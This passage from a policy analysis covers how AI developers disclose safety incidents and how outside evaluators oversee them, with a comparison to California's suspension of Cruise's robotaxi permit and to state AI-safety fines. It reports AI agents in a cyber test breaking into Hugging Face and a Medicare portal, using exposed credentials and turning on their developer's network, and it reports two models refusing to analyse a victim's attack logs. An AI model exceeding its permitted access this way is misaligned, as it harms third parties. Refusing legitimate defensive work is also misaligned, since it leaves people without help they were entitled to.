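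On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. The framework sets targets of six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need minor investigation. Incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The cases that matter most to outsiders therefore have the loosest deadline. OpenAI has a security reason for this, because early publication could point attackers to a weakness that the victim has not repaired. That is a reason to delay the public notice, but a private warning to the victim could still have a deadline of a few days.

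### The price of going first

The first company to admit to such an episode takes the bad publicity alone. A company that says nothing loses little unless someone else can reveal what happened. If it thinks only of its own account, it will disclose when

cost of disclosing now < chance of exposure × cost of being exposed.

Suppose a company would lose $100 million in business by being the first to disclose a safeguard failure, and $300 million if it were caught hiding the failure. It will stay silent unless it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in three. If a rival has already disclosed something similar, the news is less shocking, so the cost of disclosure might fall to $40 million. The company would then disclose if it thought the chance of exposure was above about 13%. That chance has probably risen too, since reporters and security teams now know what to look for. The victim's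 losses affect the decision only if they change what the company expects to pay.

The formula assumes that the company knows about the episode. A company that never searches its records avoids the decision and can truthfully say it knows of no incidents.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in fits the formula, because exposure was close to certain. Hugging Face had published a notice on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its investigators also had the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI went public a day after the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

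Anthropic and Meta followed within 15 days, as the formula predicts, but Anthropic's account supports another explanation, that OpenAI's announcement showed it what to search for. By that account, Anthropic started its review in response to the announcement and had not known about the break-ins before then, so it was not withholding them until a rival disclosed first. Once it knew, it disclosed more readily than the formula would suggest, since the victims it had reached were unaware and nobody is known to have been about to expose it.

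Anthropic also benefited from disclosing second, because its post could end with a list of ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that it had found them through a "proactive review". This was true in that no victim had complained, but Anthropic ran the review in reaction to a competitor's accident and could have run it in May.

Meta's case is a weaker test because it is unclear when the company learned of its break-in. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in testing by Irregular, the firm that Anthropic had named six days earlier. Irregular was already conducting its own investigation by then, so Meta would have had reason to expect questions even if it had wanted to stay silent. Developers that share a supplier have a harder time staying silent about a fault, because finding it at one of them is a reason to check the others.

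Google's disclosure counts most against the hope that companies will volunteer bad news. It came at least 110 days after the break-ins and 50 days after Anthropic had urged other developers to review their own tests, and only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, which seems to have prompted it. Either Google already knew about the break-ins and kept quiet until a journalist could reveal them, or it had been slow to look for them despite three public examples.

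OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering it, but the Medicare breach became public at least 43 days after OpenAI had recorded it. OpenAI may have disclosed the break-in sooner because Hugging Face had noticed the intruder, whereas Australia had not noticed the Medicare breach. The difference could also reflect how serious the incidents were, since a company might reasonably give priority to a grave incident whoever knows about it. OpenAI described the break-in as an "unprecedented cyber incident", while Australian officials rated the Medicare breach as low in impact.

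A quick first announcement can leave out a lot. Three days after OpenAI's 21 July post, executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail, and Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman had dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, supplied the exact dates of the attack. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. The full technical report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement.

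By autumn many more people could reveal such episodes. On 4 August OpenAI disclosed incidents that two outside testing partners had identified. In late September the research lab Transluce described attempts to hack a Canadian government website that resembled the earlier activity of OpenAI's agents, though it did not confidently attribute them to the company. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information* reports that, around the same time, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its systems. OpenAI stressed that a notice did not necessarily mean a system had been compromised. Still, any of those organisations can now talk to a reporter, which makes it much harder for OpenAI to keep such episodes private.

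### Six days inside OpenAI

Victims and journalists can reveal that a safeguard failed, but they usually cannot find out why, because that requires access to the company's records. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research such access after the Hugging Face break-in, under no publicly known obligation, and their account was more revealing than OpenAI's own report. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contained almost none of the models' own words and nothing about what employees had been thinking.

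The investigation had severe limits, which Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, set out for Transformer:

- Three researchers had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million entries on the agents' message board.
- They could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July.
- They received much of the data late, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said their understanding "shifted greatly" during their last visit.
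- They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents.

Reading a million entries at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, and the three researchers had 18 working days between them. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Sol may well have summarised the records accurately, but it shared its training with the models under investigation, which made it a questionable source, and the researchers had no time to check more than a sample of its work.

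The investigators' window opened a day before the alert of 27 June, so it included that warning but not the late-May sighting of the message board. It closed six days before agents turned against OpenAI's own network. The investigators could therefore describe the attack itself in detail, but had much less chance to establish how the behaviour had developed or how well the company had responded at the end.

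OpenAI had a reasonable security argument for withholding the model. After the attack, the company deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. But without the model, outsiders couldn't rerun the test to see how readily it would attack again, or whether a small change in the instructions would have prevented the attack. Jackson and Ford accept that there could be legitimate reasons for the limits. They object mainly that the company under investigation chose both the investigators and the evidence.

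Even Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had trouble investigating the safeguard failure behind it. According to Tom's Hardware, the company first tried to analyse the attack logs with two of Anthropic's models, but both refused, as a safeguard against misuse, because the logs contained real attack commands. It then turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Anthropic proposed better terms for the review of its own break-ins. In July it said it was discussing an investigation in which METR would see all the transcripts and could query the relevant models. METR had begun that investigation by early October.

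### What became of the September pledges

An investigator who arrives after an accident depends on whatever the company has kept and chooses to show. Embedded evaluators are meant to be there beforehand, as outside assessors with continuing access inside a developer. In his September essay, Dario Amodei proposed that they should have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of a company's own risk assessment staff. Their job would include reporting incidents and checking that the company follows its safety commitments, according to The Indian Express's summary. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

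The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic will pay directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture seems not to meet. An evaluator that hopes to keep selling to a client has a reason to be lenient, though it can still be honest.

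METR's arrangement with Anthropic is much closer to the original promise. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the bottom level do narrow reviews and need permission to publish, while those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator at the top level.

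OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares three of them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Its own assessments. Anthropic can ask to remove only narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture |
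| Apollo Research, at OpenAI: six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to come out, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI: six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
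| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | General findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR is the fourth organisation, and its first assessment at OpenAI will cover misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as its example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed. The July break-in happened during a cyber test, so an identical attack might fall outside METR's assessment. Apollo may catch some of this behaviour, because it will examine flagged activity and internal use.

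In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators and welcomes the work, but concludes that the access is "nothing like employee level". The engagements are short, and the evaluators cannot read Slack and face limits on whom they may talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the central purpose of Amodei's proposal.

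If the on-call staff discussed the alert of 27 June in writing, an evaluator with access to Slack could have followed the discussion and asked why the test was still running. An evaluator who sees only training data and test results would have to infer from the agents' behaviour that someone had raised an alarm.

Another term bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentions over lunch that managers ignored a warning, Apollo can follow up on the claim but cannot yet publish it. Apollo can, however, tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions, and a pattern of refusals would be informative.

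According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a summary of NPR reporting, OpenAI replied that the industry has no established standards for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The summary adds that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI also plans a second assessment by Transluce, lasting eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions. Assessing that link would be more useful than another review of the tests, because OpenAI made the wrong decision to launch GPT-4o's flattering update after people had already voiced doubts.

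Open access has drawbacks, which may explain why companies have pulled back. Mowshowitz notes that even a well-meaning company with no scandal to hide must protect its intellectual property, which makes access expensive and annoying. OpenAI has an added difficulty because METR also has researchers inside Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. But Anthropic has the same problem in reverse and gave METR much wider access.

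Under the reported terms, no evaluator can stop a training run or a release. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Those inspectors work for an agency that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish. Publication may still influence a company that fears embarrassment, but it takes time. Apollo's engagement lasts four months, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so it could launch another flagship model before the engagement ends.

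### What speaking out costs an employee

Employees can notice a failed safeguard long before any evaluator does, and they know which records to ask for. They also have a lot to lose by speaking out, because AI companies pay much of their compensation in equity, meaning shares or the right to buy them. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that, until May 2024, OpenAI's terms allowed it to take back equity it had already granted. The terms also included a non-disparagement clause with no end date, which barred departing employees from criticising the company.

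If someone with $2 million in equity saw a 10% chance of losing it by speaking publicly, the expected cost of speaking would be $200,000, and most of the benefit would go to strangers. Few people would make that trade over a vague worry, and most safety worries are vague at first. The clauses that put equity at risk may have kept people quiet without OpenAI ever enforcing them.

Altman said that the company removed these terms because it wanted current and former employees "to be able to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so". Some evidence suggests that the change made a difference. In September 2026, Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. Even without these terms, employees who own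 shares still have some financial incentive to stay quiet, because they lose money if bad news lowers the shares' value.

Some employees made their concerns public when they resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a warning that the leading companies were "gaming with our lives", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Later that month David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety systems team, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). A resignation can show the public that insiders are worried, but it is less useful for finding out whether a particular tripwire failed unless the person leaving can describe dates and decisions without breaching confidentiality.

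### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, whom the press identified as Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, some of it related to work for an outside organisation that evaluates models. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the investigators' technical contact.

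The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI responded with an open letter to its board and three of its safety and advisory bodies, asking the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and protect open discussion of safety. On 9 October OpenAI denied that it had punished them for speaking out. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter" but gave no details, saying that employment matters are private.

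Outsiders cannot judge who is right, because only OpenAI has seen the evidence against the dismissed staff. The company needs rules on what staff may share, since a careless disclosure could expose a customer's data or an unfixed weakness. It also tolerated sharp public criticism from the same staff for weeks, which counts against the idea that it simply wanted to silence them. But the dismissals came soon after an embarrassing outside investigation that they had helped with.

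Whatever the reason, employees who work with evaluators now have cause to be careful. A researcher who is unsure whether METR may see a document can avoid being fired by withholding it or asking a manager, but either choice reduces what the evaluator learns. OpenAI could limit this effect by publishing a clear list of what staff may share with assessors without asking.

Balesni has said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why these negotiations were necessary, given Altman's public pledge, and nobody had a good answer. Only an insider could report how OpenAI's staff reacted to this complaint, though an evaluator could have made it too.

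### Protection under California law

As enacted, SB 53, the California law behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, also protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees, or use a contract to silence them, for making certain reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

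SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee who sees managers ignore a tripwire in one may have a legal violation to report. That is a stronger position than OpenAI's staff had in 2024. It also makes precise wording in a framework more valuable, because an employee can show that a company missed a one-hour deadline much more easily than that it failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

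The law protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate and correct the problem. It does not list journalists or private evaluators such as METR. An engineer who gave METR an internal message about an ignored alarm might have no protection under these provisions, even if the law would have protected the engineer for sending the same message to the attorney general. The law also covers only staff who work on risk, which leaves out many others who might notice something, such as a salesperson who hears that a launch went ahead over a tester's objections.

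Outsiders cannot yet tell how often employees have used these protections, because reports to the attorney general are confidential. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

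## Cruise robotaxis: a permit that a regulator could withdraw

An evaluator or employee who finds a failed safeguard at an AI developer can report it, but cannot take the product off the market. California's regulators had that power over driverless taxis. In October 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a San Francisco company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), 22 days after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a city street.

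### Two permits and no performance test

Cruise's rival in San Francisco was Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Each company needed a DMV permit to run driverless cars on public roads and a second permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry the public. Cruise was the first of the two to charge for driverless rides in the city. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) allowed it to carry passengers on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

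Until August 2023, Waymo could charge for rides only when a safety driver was on board. On 10 August, the CPUC (2023) announced that Waymo and Cruise could both charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The commissioners had voted 3-1, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Cruise then had about 300 cars on the city's streets at night and 100 by day, according to the California Globe.

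San Francisco's transport agencies had objected to Cruise's expansion. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) records their complaints, including 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars that people reported in 911 calls in the last seven months of 2022. Most of the cars were Cruise's. One Cruise car had obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, and another had run over a fire hose. The city wanted the CPUC to define measures of readiness, publish the results for at least 30 days before any expansion, and let the fleet grow in steps.

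CPUC staff decided that these were not valid grounds for a formal protest, because a protest could not reopen an earlier commission decision or rest purely on policy objections. They checked whether Cruise's application was complete and whether its plan for protecting passengers was reasonable. Cruise argued that the DMV was responsible for judging its cars' technical performance and the city for enforcing traffic rules. John Reynolds, one of the commissioners, admitted that the CPUC did not yet have the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Six days after the vote, San Francisco (2023) asked the commission to put Cruise's approval on hold, noting that the approval did not limit fleet size.

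The regulators had let the service grow without naming an accident rate, or any other measurement, at which a company would lose its permit. The DMV could suspend a permit immediately if it judged the risk to the public unreasonable. As a tripwire, the permit therefore had a vague threshold but a clear and severe response, and the officials who decided on that response had no stake in Cruise's revenue.

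### The accident of 2 October

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a downtown street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver left the scene.

The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and later filed with the CPUC. In it, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the Cruise car was travelling at about 18.6 mph when it hit the pedestrian, having begun braking a quarter of a second earlier. To avoid her, it would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she had only just landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either.

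The car then stopped, but its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. It tried to pull over to clear the lane and dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph. Cruise could defend the first impact, but dragging her was much harder to excuse, and every car in the fleet might have done the same.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Early news reports blamed Cruise's car and omitted the Nissan. Cruise executives spent much of the night trying to correct the reports, and showed journalists a video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer wrote in the company's emergency channel that the car had moved again after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials that morning.

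The table shows what happened with four of the audiences, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

| Audience | What happened on 3 October | When it received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The part of the video showing the dragging did not play, and nobody described it | The same afternoon |
| DMV | Officials say the video ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise staff present recalled playing all of it, with glitches. Nobody described the dragging | 13 October |
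| CPUC | A Cruise employee telephoned and did not mention the dragging. The two sides disagree about whether he offered the video | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The video played properly. Officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed it | During the meeting |

Cruise's staff had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Officials therefore had to notice the dragging, the most important fact, on their own, sometimes over a poor connection. The DMV's director was already due at Cruise's offices that day to discuss a larger fleet, so the company had a commercial reason to hope the meeting would go smoothly. Quinn Emanuel heard second-hand accounts of an employee who was relieved afterwards that the DMV had not asked about the dragging.

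The California DMV (2023) stated in its suspension order that it learned of the second movement only from another government agency. Cruise's best evidence that it was not running a cover-up is that it sent the full video to a federal regulator and discussed it with the city on the same day, which a company intent on hiding the dragging would hardly have done. The DMV found out because several public bodies were looking into the same accident and talking to each other.

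### A crash report without the crash

NHTSA's Standing General Order, the federal crash-reporting rule, works as a behavioural alert. In 2023 it covered any crash that caused injury or property damage if the automated driving system had been in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. After a serious crash like this one, the company had one day to report it and ten days to send an update. The report had to describe events before, during and after the crash.

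Cruise easily met the first deadline, filing at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October. A paralegal wrote the report, which a company lawyer and a communications director were supposed to approve. The paralegal said he did not know about the dragging, and nobody discussed adding it. For the ten-day update, he sent colleagues one message asking whether there was any news of the incident or the pedestrian. One colleague, thinking only of the woman's medical condition, answered that there was none. The paralegal then told NHTSA there were no updates. Cruise first mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report on 3 November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account.

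OpenAI had a similar problem before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The people deciding whether to restart its tests lacked information that their colleagues had. A deadline ensures that a report arrives, but someone also has to check it against what the engineers know. Cruise had filed other incomplete reports besides the October ones. In its settlement with NHTSA, the company said it had reviewed its past reports and amended four to add details of what the driving system had done.

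NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rule in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report crashes that cause only trivial damage. Fewer minor reports should make the serious ones easier to spot. A longer deadline may also produce better reports when engineers are still working out what happened, but it would not have helped here, because Cruise's engineers understood the car's second movement within hours and the company still left it out of a report a week later.

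### The company's inquiry and the criminal charge

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. No one had taken charge of telling officials the full story. Senior lawyers and government affairs staff had left much of the work to an engineer, who had a bad internet connection, and some of the people briefing officials had not seen the full video. The firm called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators.

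This was a harsh report for a company to publish about itself, but it had limits. The firm did not interview the regulators, and a forensic search could not establish which video the DMV had seen. GM was also a client of the firm. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) objected that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not cover GM's, and barely covered Cruise's dealings with GM. This matters because GM owned and controlled Cruise and had its own interest in a larger robotaxi business.

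Cruise later admitted more to federal prosecutors than the inquiry had found. In November 2024 it accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors could revive the case if Cruise broke the agreement within three years.

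A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission does not prove a jury would have found the same intent. The charge also concerned the written report, while much of the inquiry dealt with meetings. Still, anyone who relied only on the inquiry would have thought intent was largely settled in Cruise's favour.

Luu, who published a summary of the inquiry's report, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies. This is plausible, since Cruise gave the DMV the full video 11 days after the accident, a shorter delay than OpenAI's in notifying Australia of the Medicare breach. If Luu is right, AI developers may be as unfamiliar as Cruise was with the candour a safety regulator expects.

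### Three fines and a lost permit

The company's biggest changes came before it paid any fine.

| Date | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | All driverless service in California |
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise pauses driverless service everywhere else | All its other markets |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall to change the software | 950 driving systems |
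| 14 December 2023 | Cruise cuts jobs, and much of its senior leadership leaves | 24% of staff |
| June 2024 | CPUC penalty | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA civil penalty | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Criminal fine | $500,000 |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis | More than $10 billion spent since 2016 |

The three fines total about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.02% of what GM had spent. The CPUC imposed the maximum fine, $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had opened negotiations by offering $75,000.

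GM had spent much of its $10 billion before the accident, so that figure overstates what the suspension cost. When GM gave up on robotaxis, it cited the time and money needed to expand the service and the growing competition. It might have left the business even without the suspension. But the suspension had closed Cruise's main market indefinitely and stopped its expansion while Waymo kept driving, which must have made further investment less attractive.

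The order of events is good evidence that the permit changed Cruise's behaviour more than the fines did. Cruise's engineers knew on 3 October that the car had driven forward with a person underneath, yet the company kept running driverless cars for three weeks. It paused service in its other markets three days after the suspension, although the DMV had no authority there, and filed the recall six days after that. NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 16 October, which probably contributed to both decisions. The fines cannot have caused either decision, except as a distant threat.

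The settlements also included conditions that might have mattered more than the money. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, NHTSA's order was to run for two years, with an optional third, and required quarterly meetings and a plan for better crash reports. GM ended the robotaxi business less than three months later, so these conditions were never properly tested.

By the standard of the other cases, the permit worked as a safeguard, though slowly. A car had shown a dangerous fault, the response was very expensive for Cruise, and the order was public. Cruise's cars stayed on the road for 22 days after the accident. The DMV went 11 days without the full video, then took another 11 to act. If Cruise had described the fault on the first day, the delay would have been half as long.

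### Does a severe penalty encourage honesty?

The threat of losing a permit can also discourage a company from telling the truth. The DMV said it suspended Cruise's testing permit because of the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. The behaviour alone might have been enough. If so, a frank briefing on 3 October could have led to the suspension three weeks earlier, while staying quiet gave Cruise a chance of keeping its permit.

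A regulator can reduce this temptation by treating honest companies more leniently. Suppose a company that reports a fault immediately can expect a four-week suspension, while one caught hiding it can expect a year. If every week off the road costs the same, a company saves money on average by hiding the fault only when the chance of being caught is below 4 in 52, or about 8%. If the suspension is a year either way, hiding the fault saves money on average unless the company is certain to be caught.

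The DMV's rules left room to give a company a shorter suspension for being honest about an accident. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no fixed length and allowed Cruise to apply for reinstatement once it had completed certain steps. Cruise could also keep testing with safety drivers. However, a company deciding what to say the morning after an accident would need to know already that honesty would shorten its suspension.

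### Waymo after Cruise

Waymo has since had problems too, and regulators have mostly dealt with them through investigations and recalls. Recalling a driverless car usually means updating its software, which the company can often do without taking the fleet off the road. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed. It had already installed the fix by then. In December 2025 it announced another recall because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

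The school bus case shows how much weaker a recall is than the power to withdraw a permit. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars kept passing its buses after the company updated their software. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off, and Waymo declined. The district could complain and publish its videos, but it had no permit to withdraw. In January 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries.

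These cases do not show that regulators should have suspended Waymo. Hitting a barrier at low speed is much less serious than trapping a person under a moving car, and a regulator that stopped the whole fleet for every fault would give companies a strong reason to report fewer faults. A recall is a reasonable first response if the update works, but if the same fault continues, the regulator needs a stronger response.

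### Could a permit work for AI models?

Regulators struggled to understand the Cruise crash even though it happened in a public place, police and firefighters came within minutes, and the car recorded it from several angles. The damage that an AI model does may leave no visible trace, and a regulator cannot suspend a permit over an incident it never hears about. Australia's officials, for example, did not notice OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal.

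Responsibility was also fairly clear. The Nissan caused the first collision, but only Cruise's software could have moved its car. An AI agent's actions can be harder to trace, as Transluce found with the attempts to hack a Canadian government website. A permit system for models would need reliable logs that link an agent's actions to its developer, and someone outside the company who can read them.

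The Cruise case shows that an agency with limited expertise can still withdraw a permit sensibly after a clear failure. The CPUC approved the expansion while admitting that it lacked the data to compare the cars with human drivers. The DMV did not need that data in October, because the video showed a car driving off with a person underneath, which was obviously unsafe. It is much harder to decide in advance whether the safeguards on a model like GPT-6 Astra are sufficient, and doing so involves the kind of judgement that the CPUC avoided.

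Whether a regulator can wait for an accident before withdrawing a permit depends on how much harm the accident could do. Cruise's accident badly injured one person and revealed a fault that engineers could fix before it hurt anyone else. Society can tolerate discovering some AI faults this way, such as an agent that exceeds its instructions and deletes a file, but not a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, because the first incident might kill thousands of people. For those risks, the permit would have to depend on tests before release, and the agency would need staff who could run the tests or at least recognise a bad one.

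Withdrawing an AI model would also work differently from withdrawing Cruise's permit. The DMV could keep Cruise's cars off California's roads, and passengers could take a Waymo or a bus. A government can make a company switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, as the US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 showed, but it cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. And if thousands of businesses depend on a model, its customers as well as its developer will press officials to leave it running.

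The two withdrawals also differed in how much the companies could know in advance. California had published its grounds for suspending a permit, and Cruise had a right to a hearing, though requesting one would not have put its cars back on the road. Anthropic had no comparable list before the order against Fable 5. Published rules let a developer prepare, and its engineers can cite them when they ask to delay a launch.

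## Fines, audits, liability and insurance

Three states had passed laws on frontier AI by the end of 2026. These laws rely mainly on fines, and none requires developers to hold a permit like the one California took away from Cruise. A company can weigh the fine for ignoring a safeguard against the cost of a delay. Lawsuits and insurance premiums can add to the cost of ignoring the safeguard.

### Three state laws and the EU AI Act

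The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the state figures appear in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
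|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Large frontier developers, under a law modelled on California's | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents | Publish a safety plan and model reports, report incidents | Much the same, plus an independent audit every year | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models, report serious incidents |
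| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
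| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Enforcement | The state's suit against OpenAI relies on other laws | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026 |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, identifies New York's shorter deadline as one of the main differences from California's law. New York dropped a requirement for outside audits before the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois deadline comes from Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, which described the bill shortly before the governor signed it. Developers in Illinois will report to the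 state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

Large developers sell their models everywhere, so the strictest state can set the practice for the whole country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard.

The EU can impose much larger fines than the states. The European Commission can also restrict the sale of a model or order its withdrawal, which is the closest equivalent to the power regulators used to stop Cruise. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

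### Eight minutes of revenue

In August 2026, press reports put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $65 billion, an unaudited figure.

| Penalty | Time a company earning $65 billion a year needs to earn it |
|---|---|
| $1 million, the most California can seek for one violation | 8 minutes |
| $3 million, the most New York or Illinois can seek for a later violation | 24 minutes |
| $30 million, New York's figure for later violations before the amendment | 4 hours |
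| $1.95 billion, or 3% of a year's revenue | 11 days |

At this rate, a day's revenue is $178 million, and a launch is worth more than that. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost the company $600 million, so it would have to expect 600 fines of $1 million before the fines alone made it wait. New York and California cut their maximum penalties while negotiating their laws, but the original maximums would not have changed this comparison much.

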